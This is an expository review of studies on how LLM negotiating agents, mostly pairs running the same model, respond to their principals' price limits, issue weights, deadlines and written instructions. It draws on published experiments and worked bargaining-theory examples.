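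When no price suits both sides, a pair of different models can behave differently from two copies of one model. In 200 such listings, two copies of o3 made no deals. When o3 bought from GPT-4.1 over the same listings, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5 per cent of them. So an agent that keeps to its limit against a copy of itself may abandon it against a more forceful buyer.

Other work from 2026 adds little about how much prices move with walk-away prices when a model negotiates with a copy of itself. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) uses a scripted counterpart, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* never changes the seller's cost. Miceli-Barone and colleagues varied both sides' walk-away prices in same-model sales, but their software set the price halfway between the final bid and ask.

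### The two slopes

The evidence that prices follow a side's limit is stronger for the buyer than for the seller. When both limits were known, two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra raised the price by about 63 cents for each dollar added to the buyer's limit, well above the 15 cents required to count a pair as responsive. With hidden limits, the Google price map also suggests that prices rise with the buyer's limit, and the tournament shows that prices at least adjust to it in five newer models. Prices also rose with the buyer's limit in the budget experiment, but mostly in mixed-model pairs and perhaps for a reason the buyer would object to.

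Of these three experiments, only the Google grid varied the seller's limit independently of everything else. Its price map suggests that the slope for the seller's limit is above zero. If the pair divided every surplus in the proportion that a signed 8.7 per cent implies, the slopes would be 0.59 for the buyer's limit and 0.41 for the seller's. The same assumption applied to the tournament gives 0.68 and 0.32 for o3, and nearly equal slopes for DeepSeek-V3. All these slopes are calculated by assuming a constant share, and nobody has measured them.

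None of the three experiments found a same-model pair whose price stayed the same when a limit changed, but none was designed to look for one. The newest models tested date from 2025. The most useful addition would be to repeat Google's second experiment with a current model and hidden limits, keeping the buyer's limit at $2,900 while raising the seller's from $1,000 to $1,900.

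## Whether agreements follow changed priorities

Suppose the buyer and the seller of the motorcycle have to agree on a handover date as well as a price. The price can be from $1,000 to $2,000, and the handover can be from today to ten weeks from now. The buyer wants the motorcycle soon, while the seller wants to ride it for the rest of the summer. Each principal divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much each issue matters to them. A side gets all of an issue's points for its best outcome, none for its worst and a proportional share in between. If they don't reach a deal, both sides score zero.

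If the buyer's weights are 80 for price and 20 for date, and the seller's are 20 and 80, each side should give way on what matters less to it. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling. If they agree on $1,000 and a handover in ten weeks, both score 80. Splitting both issues evenly, at $1,500 and five weeks, gives each side only 50.

### The weight-reversal test

If the buyer's weights are reversed to 20 for price and 80 for date while the seller's stay the same, both sides care mainly about the date, and every point one side gains is a point the other loses. An even split, 50 points each, is now a reasonable result, so a habit of splitting evenly is visible only in the first case. A pair with that habit settles on $1,500 and five weeks in both cases, while a responsive pair changes its agreement.

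A model may also have learned that buyers care about price and sellers about timing, so two copies of it might always give the buyer the low price and the seller the late date, whatever their instructions. This looks like expert bargaining in the first case, but in the second, where the buyer's weights are reversed, it leaves the buyer with 20 points and the seller with 80. Reversing the seller's weights as well gives four combinations, which the table shows with the buyer's score first.

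| Buyer's weights (price/date) | Seller's weights (price/date) | Responsive pair | Always an even split | Always a low price and a late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | 20/80 | 80, 80 | 50, 50 | 80, 80 |
| 20/80 | 20/80 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| 80/20 | 80/20 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 80, 20 |
| 20/80 | 80/20 | 80, 80 | 50, 50 | 20, 20 |

The weights have to change a lot, because a small change may rightly have no effect. Let w be the buyer's weight on price, with the seller's weights fixed at 20 and 80. As long as w is above 20, price matters relatively more to the buyer than to the seller, so the buyer should get the $1,000 price before getting anything on the date. If y is the buyer's share of the date issue (zero for ten weeks, one for today), the buyer scores w + (100 − w)y and the seller scores 80(1 − y). The Nash solution maximises the product of the two scores, which gives

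y = (50 − w)/(100 − w),

or zero if w is 50 or more. Lowering the buyer's weight on price from 80 to 50 should therefore change nothing. At a weight of 40, the handover moves from ten weeks to about 8.3, and at 30 to about 7.1.

When w reaches 20, the two sides have the same weights, and many agreements give each of them 50 points, from $1,000 with a handover in 6.25 weeks to $2,000 with a handover in 3.75 weeks. The date is a better issue to watch than the price because, when the buyer's weights are reversed, the price may not change, but the date has to come forward by at least 3.75 weeks for both sides to score 50.

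### Measuring a trade

One measure is the joint score as a share of the best possible joint score. *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best joint score is the sum, over the issues, of whichever side's weight is larger. In the first case that is 80 + 80 = 160, so an even split achieves 100/160, or 62.5 per cent. After the reversal, the best joint score is 20 + 80 = 100, and every agreement reaches it, including one that gives the buyer everything, so the measure no longer separates fair deals from lopsided ones.

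Another measure is the distance from the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements that can't be improved for one side without hurting the other. In *The Price of Thought*, Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025) divide the largest gain that one side could make without the other losing points by the highest score that either side could get, then subtract the result from one. In the first case, an even split gives each side 50 points. At $1,000 and 6.25 weeks, the seller would still have 50, but the buyer would have 87.5. The buyer has missed 37.5 of a possible 100 points, so the even split scores 0.625. Like the joint score, this measure gives every agreement the maximum score when the weights match.

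Neither measure shows whether each principal's weights affected the deal. To find out, the tester changes one side's weight on an issue and compares how the issue is divided before and after. When the buyer's weight on the date rises from 20 to 80, the buyer's share of that issue rises from 0 to a value between 0.375 and 0.625 in a responsive pair, and does not change in either habitual pair.

### Rental agreements in 2024

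Davidson and colleagues had copies of the same model negotiate with each other, and compared cases where both sides gave the issues the same weights with cases where the weights differed. Their six models are long obsolete, but the experiment is close to the test described here. One agent advised a landlord and the other a tenant on issues such as the rent and the deposit. Each agent had a private table of points. The two had up to ten rounds to agree on every issue, and scored zero if they failed. Each model played both roles and both starting positions. All models had at least 25 runs except GPT-4, which averaged just over 15 because of its cost.

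In the two-issue games where the sides had opposed interests on both issues, completed deals always have an average score of 0.50 when the sides' weights match, because one side's gain is the other's loss. The average can be higher if the weights differ.

| Model on both sides | Deals, matching weights | Deals, differing weights | Average score in deals, differing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat-bison | 12% | 19% | 0.52 |
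| Claude 2 | 60% | 68% | 0.53 |
| command | 40% | 35% | 0.56 |
| command-light | 58% | 30% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 5% | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 35% | 0.55 |

The agents hardly traded. The paper does not give the differing weights, so the size of the missed gain is uncertain. With weights of 80/20 and 20/80, the best possible average would be 0.80, and Claude 2's 0.53 would be a tenth of the way from an even split to that best. With milder weights of 2:1 and 1:2, the best would be 0.67, and Claude 2 would be about a fifth of the way. An average below 0.50, like command-light's, means the agents got less of what they valued than an even split would have given them, though command-light's standard error of 0.15 makes chance a likely explanation. GPT-4's figure is based on about one deal.

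A simpler game in the same study suggests that some models tended to compromise even when they had no reason to. The two sides negotiated a single issue on which they wanted the same thing, such as a lease of 36 months rather than 6, so neither could gain from a compromise. When they reached agreement, two copies of GPT-4 scored 0.99 of the possible points, two copies of GPT-3.5 scored 0.78, and two copies of Claude 2 scored 0.61. An issue of this kind is easy to add to any test, and an agent that reads its instructions and asks one question is unlikely to get it wrong.

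The study used only these two settings rather than varying the weights systematically. It reports scores but not the agreed terms, so it doesn't show whether the rent or the deposit changed, or which side's weights caused the change.

### Three games in three languages

Hakimov and colleagues tested more recent models in English, German and Italian, again with the same model on both sides. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen-3 and DeepSeek-v3.1. They tested most of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem before it replies.

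In one of the games, Deal or No Deal, two players divide a few items that they value differently. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example with three books, a hat and two balls. One player values each book and ball at 2 and the hat at 0, while the other values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. The first player should get the books and the second should get the hat. If they also take one ball each, both score 8.

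In Hakimov and colleagues' version, each player sends up to five messages and then submits a secret list of the items it claims. If the lists conflict, both players score zero. In half the games, each player had to maximise its own score. The table gives the English results for those games, excluding any that ended when a player broke a rule.

| Model on both sides | Reasoning | Games | Deals | Deals on the Pareto frontier | Failures from a wrong list |
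|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 20 | 19 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 20 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | on | 20 | 19 | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | off | 18 | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | on | 20 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | off | 18 | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | off | 19 | 13 | 7 | 6 |

These results are much better than those of 2024, at least for the strongest models. The items and values changed from game to game, so a pair that habitually divided the items the same way would rarely have reached the frontier. Claude Sonnet 4's 18 out of 20 is therefore good evidence that its deals reflected what the two sides valued. With so few games, however, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent.

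GPT-5's poor result without reasoning has little to do with priorities. In 12 of its 18 games, the agents failed because at least one of them submitted the wrong list, often after they had agreed on a division. Sometimes an agent claimed the items it had just promised to the other side. A tester who looked only at the final scores could mistake these errors for a failure to trade. Other deals scored lower than they could have because agents claimed items worth nothing to them or left items unclaimed.

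The strongest pairs succeeded partly by being candid. With reasoning on, the Claude agents described their relative preferences in 19 of the 20 games and never misrepresented them, although each was supposed to maximise its own score. This openness works well between two copies of a truthful model, but in a mixed-model pair the other agent could exploit it.

Results also varied by language. Hakimov and colleagues used the same items and values in all three languages, but the share of Claude's games that ended on the frontier fell from 90 per cent in English to 75 in German and 65 in Italian. For GPT-5 with reasoning, the share fell from 70 per cent in English to 50 in German and 55 in Italian. With 20 games, differences of this size could be chance, but if they are real, they come from the model, not the principals' terms.

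Another of the games comes closer to a weight-reversal test. Two players in a sinking hot-air balloon choose which items to keep within a weight limit, and both benefit from whatever they keep. The researchers gave the players either identical or opposite preferences. Because the players share the items instead of dividing them, opposite preferences create a conflict, whereas in the motorcycle sale they created room for a trade.

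When the players had opposite preferences, the one who spoke first tended to do better. Averaged over the three languages, the first player in a pair of Qwen-3 copies with reasoning got 93 per cent of its best possible score, and the second got 63 per cent. The figures were 90 and 76 for GPT-5 with reasoning, and 74 and 72 for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning. Hakimov and colleagues see nothing in the rules that favours the first player, and attribute the gap to the first proposal shaping the talks and to agents repeating it. In some pairs, then, the division of items depended on who spoke first as well as on the players' priorities.

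The agents in the third game only have to arrange objects identically on two grids, so they have no private values. The study's main result, that reasoning raised GPT-5's average score by 31.4 points, includes this game and therefore doesn't measure how well deals follow priorities. The study did not vary one side's preferences step by step while holding the other's fixed.

### The missing one-sided test

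No published study from 2026 appears to do this either, though several come close. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ask whether agents fall back on even splits when better trades exist, using tasks whose best possible outcome is known. Requiring agents to follow a structured protocol brought the deal rate to 100 per cent for both models they tested, but agents that always split evenly could also reach that rate.

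*From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that, across 160 tasks, contracts came within a small margin of the Pareto frontier 21.2 per cent of the time for Claude and 14.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. These rates are far lower than those from Deal or No Deal, where the few items can be divided in only a limited number of ways. *From Chats to Markets* groups contracts by model, but this does not establish that the same model played both sides, so the rates may not describe same-model pairs.

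The closest study to this question is *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), in which Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Each condition had 100 trials, and each trial used new random weights for the terms. In some conditions, one or both agents also saw a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

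Agents may split evenly because they don't know each other's weights, so the condition in which both see a summary is a useful control. The summary helped only a little. The sum of the two sides' scores, each on a scale from zero to one, rose from 1.096 when neither side had the summary to 1.148 when both did. When only the seller's agent had it, the buyer's score went up and the seller's went down. The agents' written reasoning showed that they understood the other side's priorities, but they often made concessions without asking for anything valuable in return. Requiring them to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient.

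Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the final agreements depended much more on the first price proposed than on either side's weights. This is the best evidence so far that two copies of a recent model can reach deals that neglect their principals' priorities, but the comparison may exaggerate the neglect. As with price limits, the weights may shape the opening offer, in which case part of the offer's influence is due to the weights. As in the motorcycle example, even an ideal pair would reach the same deal after many changes in weights and a very different deal after others, which weakens any simple correlation between weights and deals.

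The existing data could probably settle whether agreements follow changed priorities, without new negotiations. Because both sides' weights are random, a regression of each term on the buyer's and seller's weights, leaving out the opening price, would estimate how much each principal's priorities affected the deal.

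## Whether deadlines and impatience change the deal

A principal's terms can also include time. The motorcycle's buyer may need it by Friday, or may simply want the agent to stop haggling. An agent's instructions can express this in four ways:

- a fixed last round, such as ten offers in total
- a cost for each round of delay, such as losing 10 per cent of the gain with every refusal
- a limit in real time, such as five minutes
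- a plain instruction to settle quickly.

Different kinds of time pressure should affect the deal differently. Economic theory gives an exact price when bargaining has a last round or when delay has a set cost. A real-time limit works like a last round, but only if the agent can tell how many more messages it has time for. An instruction to settle quickly doesn't put a figure on the cost of delay, so we can predict which way the price should move but not how far.

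### What a cost of delay should do

In Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1 measures each party's patience. A dollar gained one round later is worth δ dollars now, so a party with δ = 0.9 loses 10 per cent of its gain with each round of delay. The seller's discount factor is δ_s and the buyer's is δ_b. Each party knows the other's limit and discount factor, and there is no last round.

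Let x be the seller's share of the surplus when the seller makes the offer, and y the buyer's share when the buyer does. A buyer who refuses the seller's offer can get y one round later, which is worth δ_b·y now. The seller therefore has to leave the buyer exactly that much, so 1 − x = δ_b·y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ_s·x. Solving the two equations for x gives the price when the seller moves first:

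p = c + (v − c)(1 − δ_b)/(1 − δ_sδ_b).

The buyer accepts this price immediately. Nobody actually pays for delay, but the threat of it determines the split.

The table gives the price for a motorcycle with v = $2,000 and c = $1,000, using 0.59 for a patient party and 0.28 for an impatient one.

| | Patient seller (0.59) | Impatient seller (0.28) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient buyer (0.59) | $1,629 | $1,491 |
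| Impatient buyer (0.28) | $1,862 | $1,781 |

Becoming impatient reduces a side's share of the surplus. The impatient seller still gets nearly half the surplus from a patient buyer, but only because the seller makes the first offer. If the buyer made it instead, the price would be $1,138. According to *Information Bargaining* (2025), when the two sides are equally patient, the side that makes the first offer gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus, which approaches one half as δ approaches 1.

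Even small losses from delay can greatly change the split of the surplus, because it depends on how the two sides' losses compare. If the buyer loses 2 per cent per round and the seller 1 per cent, the seller should get about two thirds of the surplus. Human bargaining shows a similar pattern. Bergemann and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers got lower prices.

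### What a last round should do

*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) treats deadlines and discount factors as separate constraints. If the parties know which round is last, they can work backwards from it. If neither side loses anything by waiting, the seller opens and there are ten offers, the buyer makes the last one. The buyer can then propose $1,000 because the seller has no later chance to get more, so the buyer has no reason to accept a higher price earlier. With eleven offers, the seller makes the last one and the predicted price is $2,000.

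This effect is smaller when both sides lose value with each round, but it doesn't disappear. If each loses 10 per cent per round, the predicted price is $1,343 with ten offers, $1,691 with eleven and $1,526 with no last round. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a bargaining agent whose code uses Rubinstein's formula when there is no limit on rounds and works backwards from the last round when there is one. A language model only writes the agent's messages.

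When two sides take turns and the number of offers is even, the side that opens never makes the last offer. A tester who always allows ten offers therefore can't separate the effect of opening from the effect of not going last. The tester should also run some negotiations with eleven offers, so that the side that opens can also go last.

### Google's busy agents

In 2024, Deng and colleagues used Rubinstein's formula in reverse to infer patience from prices. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra were given both limits, and the seller's agent always made the first offer. Neither prompt included a discount factor. In one version, both prompts called for patience. In the other, the seller's prompt described "a busy agent" that wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly lower price, and the buyer's prompt was changed in a similar way.

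When the buyer's limit was at least $2,000, the price bias (the seller's share minus one half) averaged about 0.13 for the patient pairs and 0.28 for the busy ones. If both agents in a pair are equally patient, the patient pairs' seller's share of 0.63 implies a δ of about 0.59, and the busy pairs' share of 0.78 implies a δ of about 0.28, as in the table above.

The test doesn't show that either agent responded to its own principal, because both sides' patience changed together. According to the formula, making both agents impatient raises the price from $1,629 to $1,781. By the same formula, an impatient buyer alone would raise the price by $233, while an impatient seller alone would lower it by $138. The price would therefore also have risen if only the buyer's agent had reacted to its new instructions.

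The busy prompt also told the agents to accept a slightly worse price. An agent that does so may be following that instruction without considering any penalty for delay, and this experiment had none. The inferred δ therefore measures obedience to the prompt as well as impatience.

The figure of 0.28 depends heavily on what else is in the prompt, so it isn't a fixed trait of the model either. When the seller's agent didn't know the buyer's limit, busy pairs split the surplus about evenly. In the formula, that would imply almost perfect patience, though the formula doesn't strictly apply when a limit is hidden. Letting the buyer make the first offer would have helped test whether impatience explains the seller's advantage. With a δ of 0.28 on both sides, the seller's share should then fall from 78 to 22 per cent. If it stayed high, the advantage would come from the seller's role or prompt instead.

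### Making one side impatient

The supply-chain experiment in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* set each side's patience separately. In its main block of 2,160 negotiations, each of nine models bargained only against a copy of itself. The design was balanced, with the same number of runs for every combination of two buyer types, two openers and four pairs of discount factors. Both agents knew both discount factors and were instructed to maximise profit after discounting for delay.

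The agents reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and achieved 95.4 per cent of the best possible joint profit before the cost of delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, and after the cost of delay they kept 66.2 per cent of the best possible profit. In the benchmark, an equilibrium from a 2015 model by Feng, Lai and Lu, self-interested parties always agree, take 1.25 rounds on average and keep 96.4 per cent.

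Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-Max both achieved 98.7 per cent before the discount for delay, but their results differed greatly after it. Gemini-2.5-Flash agreed after 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3 per cent, while Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds and kept 50.8 per cent. A real firm would rarely lose this much, because a round between two agents takes seconds, and the paper treats the discounted figure as a stress test. Still, the agents had explicit instructions to account for the discount, and most of them bargained for too long by that standard.

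The next table shows how each side's patience affected the deal. The seller's production cost was $30 per unit, and the retail price was $60.

| Buyer's δ | Seller's δ | Rounds | Buyer's share, benchmark | Buyer's share, agents | Unit price, high demand | Unit price, low demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.39 | 51.3% | 51.5% | $42.54 | $42.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.09 | 25.0% | 51.3% | $43.19 | $41.60 |
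| 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.63 | 13.1% | 40.2% | $46.07 | $44.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 2.82 | 91.4% | 70.9% | $37.56 | $37.32 |

Severe impatience moved the price against the impatient side, as expected. When the buyer's δ fell from 0.9 to 0.4, the unit price rose by $3.53 for high-demand buyers and $2.27 for low-demand ones. When the seller's δ fell by the same amount, the price dropped by $4.98 for high-demand buyers and $4.70 for low-demand ones. Each comparison changed only one side's δ, so the results are evidence that same-model pairs respond to each principal's patience.

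The response was much weaker than in the benchmark, though. The buyer's impatience reduced the buyer's share of the surplus by 11 percentage points instead of 38, and the seller's impatience reduced the seller's share by 19 points instead of 40. The drop was therefore about 30 per cent of the predicted size for buyers and just under half for sellers. This is not very different from people in the laboratory, who respond to a change in their fallback about half as much as theory predicts.

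Moderate impatience had no visible effect on the split. A buyer with a discount factor (δ) of 0.7 who agrees in the third round has lost about half the value of the deal, and should be in a much weaker position than a seller with 0.9. The buyer's share should have fallen by 26 points, but it fell by 0.2. With more than 500 deals in each condition, chance could hide a change of at most about four points. The agents apparently noticed the discount factor, since they settled a little sooner, but they treated it more as a reason to hurry than as a weakness the other side could exploit.

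Which side opened the talks also made little difference. Both prompts stated that the side making an offer gets the larger share, but buyers got 54.1 per cent of the surplus when they opened and 52.8 per cent when they didn't.

Mixed-model pairs responded to patience by a similar amount. In the paper's 1,440 negotiations between flagship models of different companies, the buyer's share was 46.1 per cent when the buyer had a δ of 0.4 and the seller 0.9, and 80.6 per cent when these values were reversed. The difference is about 35 points, compared with 31 in the same-model pairs. The same-model figure includes weaker models, so the comparison isn't exact, but it doesn't suggest that sharing a model makes a pair less sensitive to patience.

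In all of these results, both agents could see how patient each side was. The price may have risen because the buyer's agent conceded sooner, or because the seller's agent saw the buyer's discount factor and pressed harder. A real principal would usually keep urgency private, and the paper lists hidden patience as untested.

### Stating a different patience

A principal doesn't have to give the agent its true discount factor. An extension of the same experiment, also with same-model pairs, calculated what each principal would have earned if its agent had used a factor of 0.4, 0.7 or 0.9.

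When the true δ was 0.9, stating it in the prompt gave the best average result for all nine models as sellers but for only four as buyers. The other five earned their principals more when the prompt understated the buyer's patience, usually by giving δ as 0.7. One possible reason, based on the table, is that lowering the figure from 0.9 to 0.7 lost the buyer's side almost none of the surplus, and the talks ended about 0.3 rounds sooner.

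When the seller's true δ was 0.7, by contrast, seven of the nine models did better with a stated δ of 0.9 than with the true value, so honestly stating moderate urgency would have cost most of these sellers money.

The reported gains from choosing the best figure are probably too high. Each gain is measured from the honest setting to whichever of the three settings did best in the same data, so it can never be negative. But separate tests confirm that earnings did vary with the stated patience. The results also depend on the other side's agent believing the figure in its prompt, which a real opponent would have no reason to do.

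### Deadlines in real time

An agent that can count offers may still fail to track how much time is left. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of one model negotiate a job contract within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. Each message used time as if it were spoken at 150 words per minute. Agents in the control condition were told the time limit only at the start, while those in the other condition also saw the remaining time at every turn.

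Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, closed 32 per cent of deals when they saw a countdown of the remaining time and 4 per cent when they didn't. Their offers were hardly better with the countdown, since the joint value of the first offers differed by only 0.2 per cent. They closed more deals because they accepted a larger share of offers, 4.5 per cent with the countdown and 0.6 per cent without it.

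The same pairs closed 98 to 100 per cent of deals when the limit was five to nine messages. In the timed control condition, an average message of 93 words took about 37 seconds, so even the shortest limit left time for about six messages. The agents could therefore reach a deal in five messages, but seldom did when they had to work out for themselves that they had time for only about six.

Pairs closed more deals with a vague warning than with an exact countdown of the seconds left. The warning was a reminder at the start of each turn that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency. It did not include the time left. Agents may therefore react more strongly to being told to hurry than to the deadline itself, which makes the wording of Google's busy prompt look even more important.

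The effect also varied by model. The countdown raised the deal rate from 44.7 to 72.0 per cent for GPT-4.1, but only from 31.3 to 31.7 per cent for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed less than 4 per cent of deals in every version, so it may have had trouble reaching any agreement, rather than tracking time. In follow-up runs in May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues told agents to estimate the elapsed time themselves before each move. This raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's deal rate from 1.7 to 35.7 per cent, more than the countdown did, but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's.

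Both agents in each pair were the same model, but they also had the same deadline. The study reports how often they agreed and how much they gained together, not which side got the better terms. It shows that a principal's deadline can have little effect on an agent, but not which side ends up worse off when the deadline does have an effect.

### A deadline on one side

No published experiment appears to give a private deadline to only one agent in a same-model pair. *TERMS-Bench* comes fairly close. It changes the counterpart's urgency in one set of negotiations, but the counterpart is a script.

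The right response to such a deadline depends on whether the seller has other buyers. If the buyer's agent has to finish by the sixth offer and the seller's agent may continue to the tenth, the talks end at the sixth for both. When neither side has an alternative, the seller has as much to lose as the buyer. But if the seller's agent hasn't been told about the deadline, it may hold out for too long. Disclosing the deadline may then help the buyer, whereas disclosing a walk-away price usually hurts. If the seller has other buyers waiting, only the buyer loses when time runs out, so the buyer's agent has good reason to concede early.

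*GLEE* (2024), a benchmark of economic games for language models, can already test the effect of hidden impatience, because it gives each player its own discount factor (δ) and can hide it from the other. The settings listed in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) combine four discount factors for each player, from 0.8 to 1.0, with either 12 rounds or no last round. Even this narrow range should produce large differences in price if the agents know each other's discount factors. In the motorcycle example, a seller who makes the first offer with a δ of 0.95 against a buyer with 0.8 should get $1,833, and $1,208 if the two discount factors are swapped.

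A test of deadlines could use the same motorcycle with limits of $1,000 and $2,000. The seller's agent would always have ten offers, while the buyer's private instructions would end the talks after four, six or ten. In half the runs, the seller would have no other buyer, and in the other half, a dealer would be willing to pay $1,400. The tester would compare deal rates as well as prices, because ignoring a deadline will show up mostly as a failure to close.

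## What happens when real people write the instructions

In the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the instructions, so they could state a limit, a weight or a discount factor as a number. Ordinary people give an agent a few figures and some advice, and leave out much of what matters to them. Of three recent studies that used real people's instructions, two seem to contradict each other. In Project Deal, Anthropic detected no effect on prices when owners asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but in *Agentic Interactions*, the text of people's prompts accounted for most of the variation in how well their agents did. The third, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), suggests that what people leave out may matter more than how they word the rest.

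### Limit, target, tactic and tone

The owner of the motorcycle can tell her agent four different kinds of thing:

- a limit, the price below which she would rather keep the motorcycle ("Don't sell for less than $1,400")
- a target, the price she hopes for or wants to ask ("I'd like $1,900")
- a tactic, a rule about which offers to make ("Open high and come down slowly")
- a tone, a rule about how the messages should sound ("Be friendly").

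Of an owner's instructions, only her limit, c, enters directly into her gain from a sale, p − c. If two owners have the same limit but one has a higher target, the Nash price is the same for both. In practice, a target can still raise the price because the agent may use it as the opening offer, and a tactic can raise it too. Tone should make no difference unless the other agent reacts to it. Zhang and colleagues think this happened in TERMS-Bench, where agents seemed to concede too much to a friendly script.

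Some instructions could fit more than one of these categories. An agent told to "negotiate hard" may open high and concede slowly, or it may write stern messages and still accept the midpoint.

### Sixty-nine owners and four markets

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how an agent trading for them should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into a prompt for each person's agent and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled in a Slack channel without consulting their owners. In the one market whose deals the owners carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

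This market was run four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, so all deals were between copies of the same model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Haiku, so about half the deals in those runs, or roughly a quarter of all deals, would be between different models.

Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark whether each participant had asked for aggressive bargaining. Goods from sellers who had asked for it were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell (p = 0.43). They also sold for about $6 more, but that difference shrank to $0.95 (p = 0.275) once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid $0.56 more than other buyers (p = 0.778). The differences in sale rate, adjusted sale price and price paid by buyers are all compatible with no effect.

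The link between asking prices and sale prices doesn't show that a higher target gets an owner a better deal, because the owners chose their own asking prices. Someone selling a good bicycle will ask for more, and get more, than someone selling ping-pong balls. A few expensive belongings, perhaps unsold, probably account for much of the $26 gap between the asking prices of aggressive and other sellers, since that gap is larger than the average sale price of $20.05.

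On the other hand, naming a high price may be one of the ways in which an aggressive owner bargains. Anthropic's adjustment would then remove part of the effect it was meant to measure. The adjusted analysis looks at how far the sale price got from the owner's minimum towards the asking price. Suppose two owners have similar lamps and would both accept $40. One asks $60, and the other, who wants aggressive bargaining, asks $100. If both agents end up halfway, the lamps sell for $50 and $70. The adjusted measure is one half for both lamps, so it shows no effect, although the aggressive owner got $20 more. (This measure is a fraction, so the $0.95 is presumably a conversion into dollars.)

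The estimates are also imprecise. For buyers, the p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −$3.30 to +$4.50 for the effect of asking for aggressive bargaining. Buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than those with Haiku, which is well inside that interval, so asking for aggressive bargaining may have saved buyers as much as having the better model did. Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions is therefore weaker for buyers than it sounds. It is better supported for sellers, because having Opus was worth $2.68 to them, just above their interval of about −$0.75 to +$2.65.

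Anthropic assigned the models at random in the two mixed markets, but the owners chose their own bargaining styles. The analysis of aggressive buyers compares people who bought from the same seller, but those people may have bought different things. Mistakes in Claude's reading of the interviews would make any real effect look smaller. If half the participants were aggressive and Claude misjudged one in ten people in each group, the measured difference would be 80 per cent of the true one.

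Each of these results is a single figure for same-model and mixed-model markets combined. Aggressive instructions might help Opus against Haiku but do nothing between two copies of Opus, and that difference would be hidden in a combined figure. Anthropic could check by repeating the analysis on the two Opus-only runs. Those runs still differ somewhat from the two-agent negotiations in earlier experiments, because other buyers could join in. For example, when an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, several buyers bid the price up to $65.

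The agents followed at least some of their owners' instructions. One participant wanted an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent kept this up throughout. In one of the Opus-only markets, it bought a folding bicycle that needed repairs. The seller's agent asked for about $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65, halfway between the two offers. The buyer's agent followed the instruction about tone, but two agents that habitually split the difference would have agreed on the same price without it. When a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle for the same owner to the same buyer, the price was $38. Neither owner's instructions had changed, so the $27 difference came from the models or from chance.

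### One car and many prompts

For *Agentic Interactions*, the economists Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra asked people to write two prompts, one for an agent buying a 2020 Toyota Camry with 45,000 miles on it and one for an agent selling it. If the talks failed, the seller would trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide and the Nash price was $20,000. Writers earned a dollar for each $1,000 of surplus, averaged over their two agents. If a writer's seller sold at $21,000 and their buyer paid $20,000, the surpluses were $3,000 and $2,000, and the bonus was $2.50. Writers could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their prompts.

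Other participants bargained over the same car themselves, in real time and under much the same rules. The agents' outcomes varied at least as much as the human ones, and if anything more, even though a model brings the same habits to every negotiation. The agents' outcomes clustered at an even split and at a surplus of zero, which is also the score for failed talks.

The spread in outcomes is evidence against a model default that overrides whatever people write, but we can't conclude from it that deals follow what principals want, because everyone in the experiment wanted the same thing. They all had the same two outside options and the same reason to maximise surplus. If only those aims and limits had mattered, any price differences should have come from random variation in the model's output. Instead, some people got better deals because they wrote better prompts. Imas and his colleagues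 call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and found that it varied with people's characteristics.

The prompt writers' personal traits explained about 16.9 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and embeddings of the prompts (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) explained 63 per cent. These percentages shouldn't be added, because the agents never learned who had written a prompt, so a writer's personality could affect the deal only through the text. If both figures describe the same variation, traits account for at most about a quarter of what the text explains. Some traits also had the opposite effect from when people bargained for themselves.

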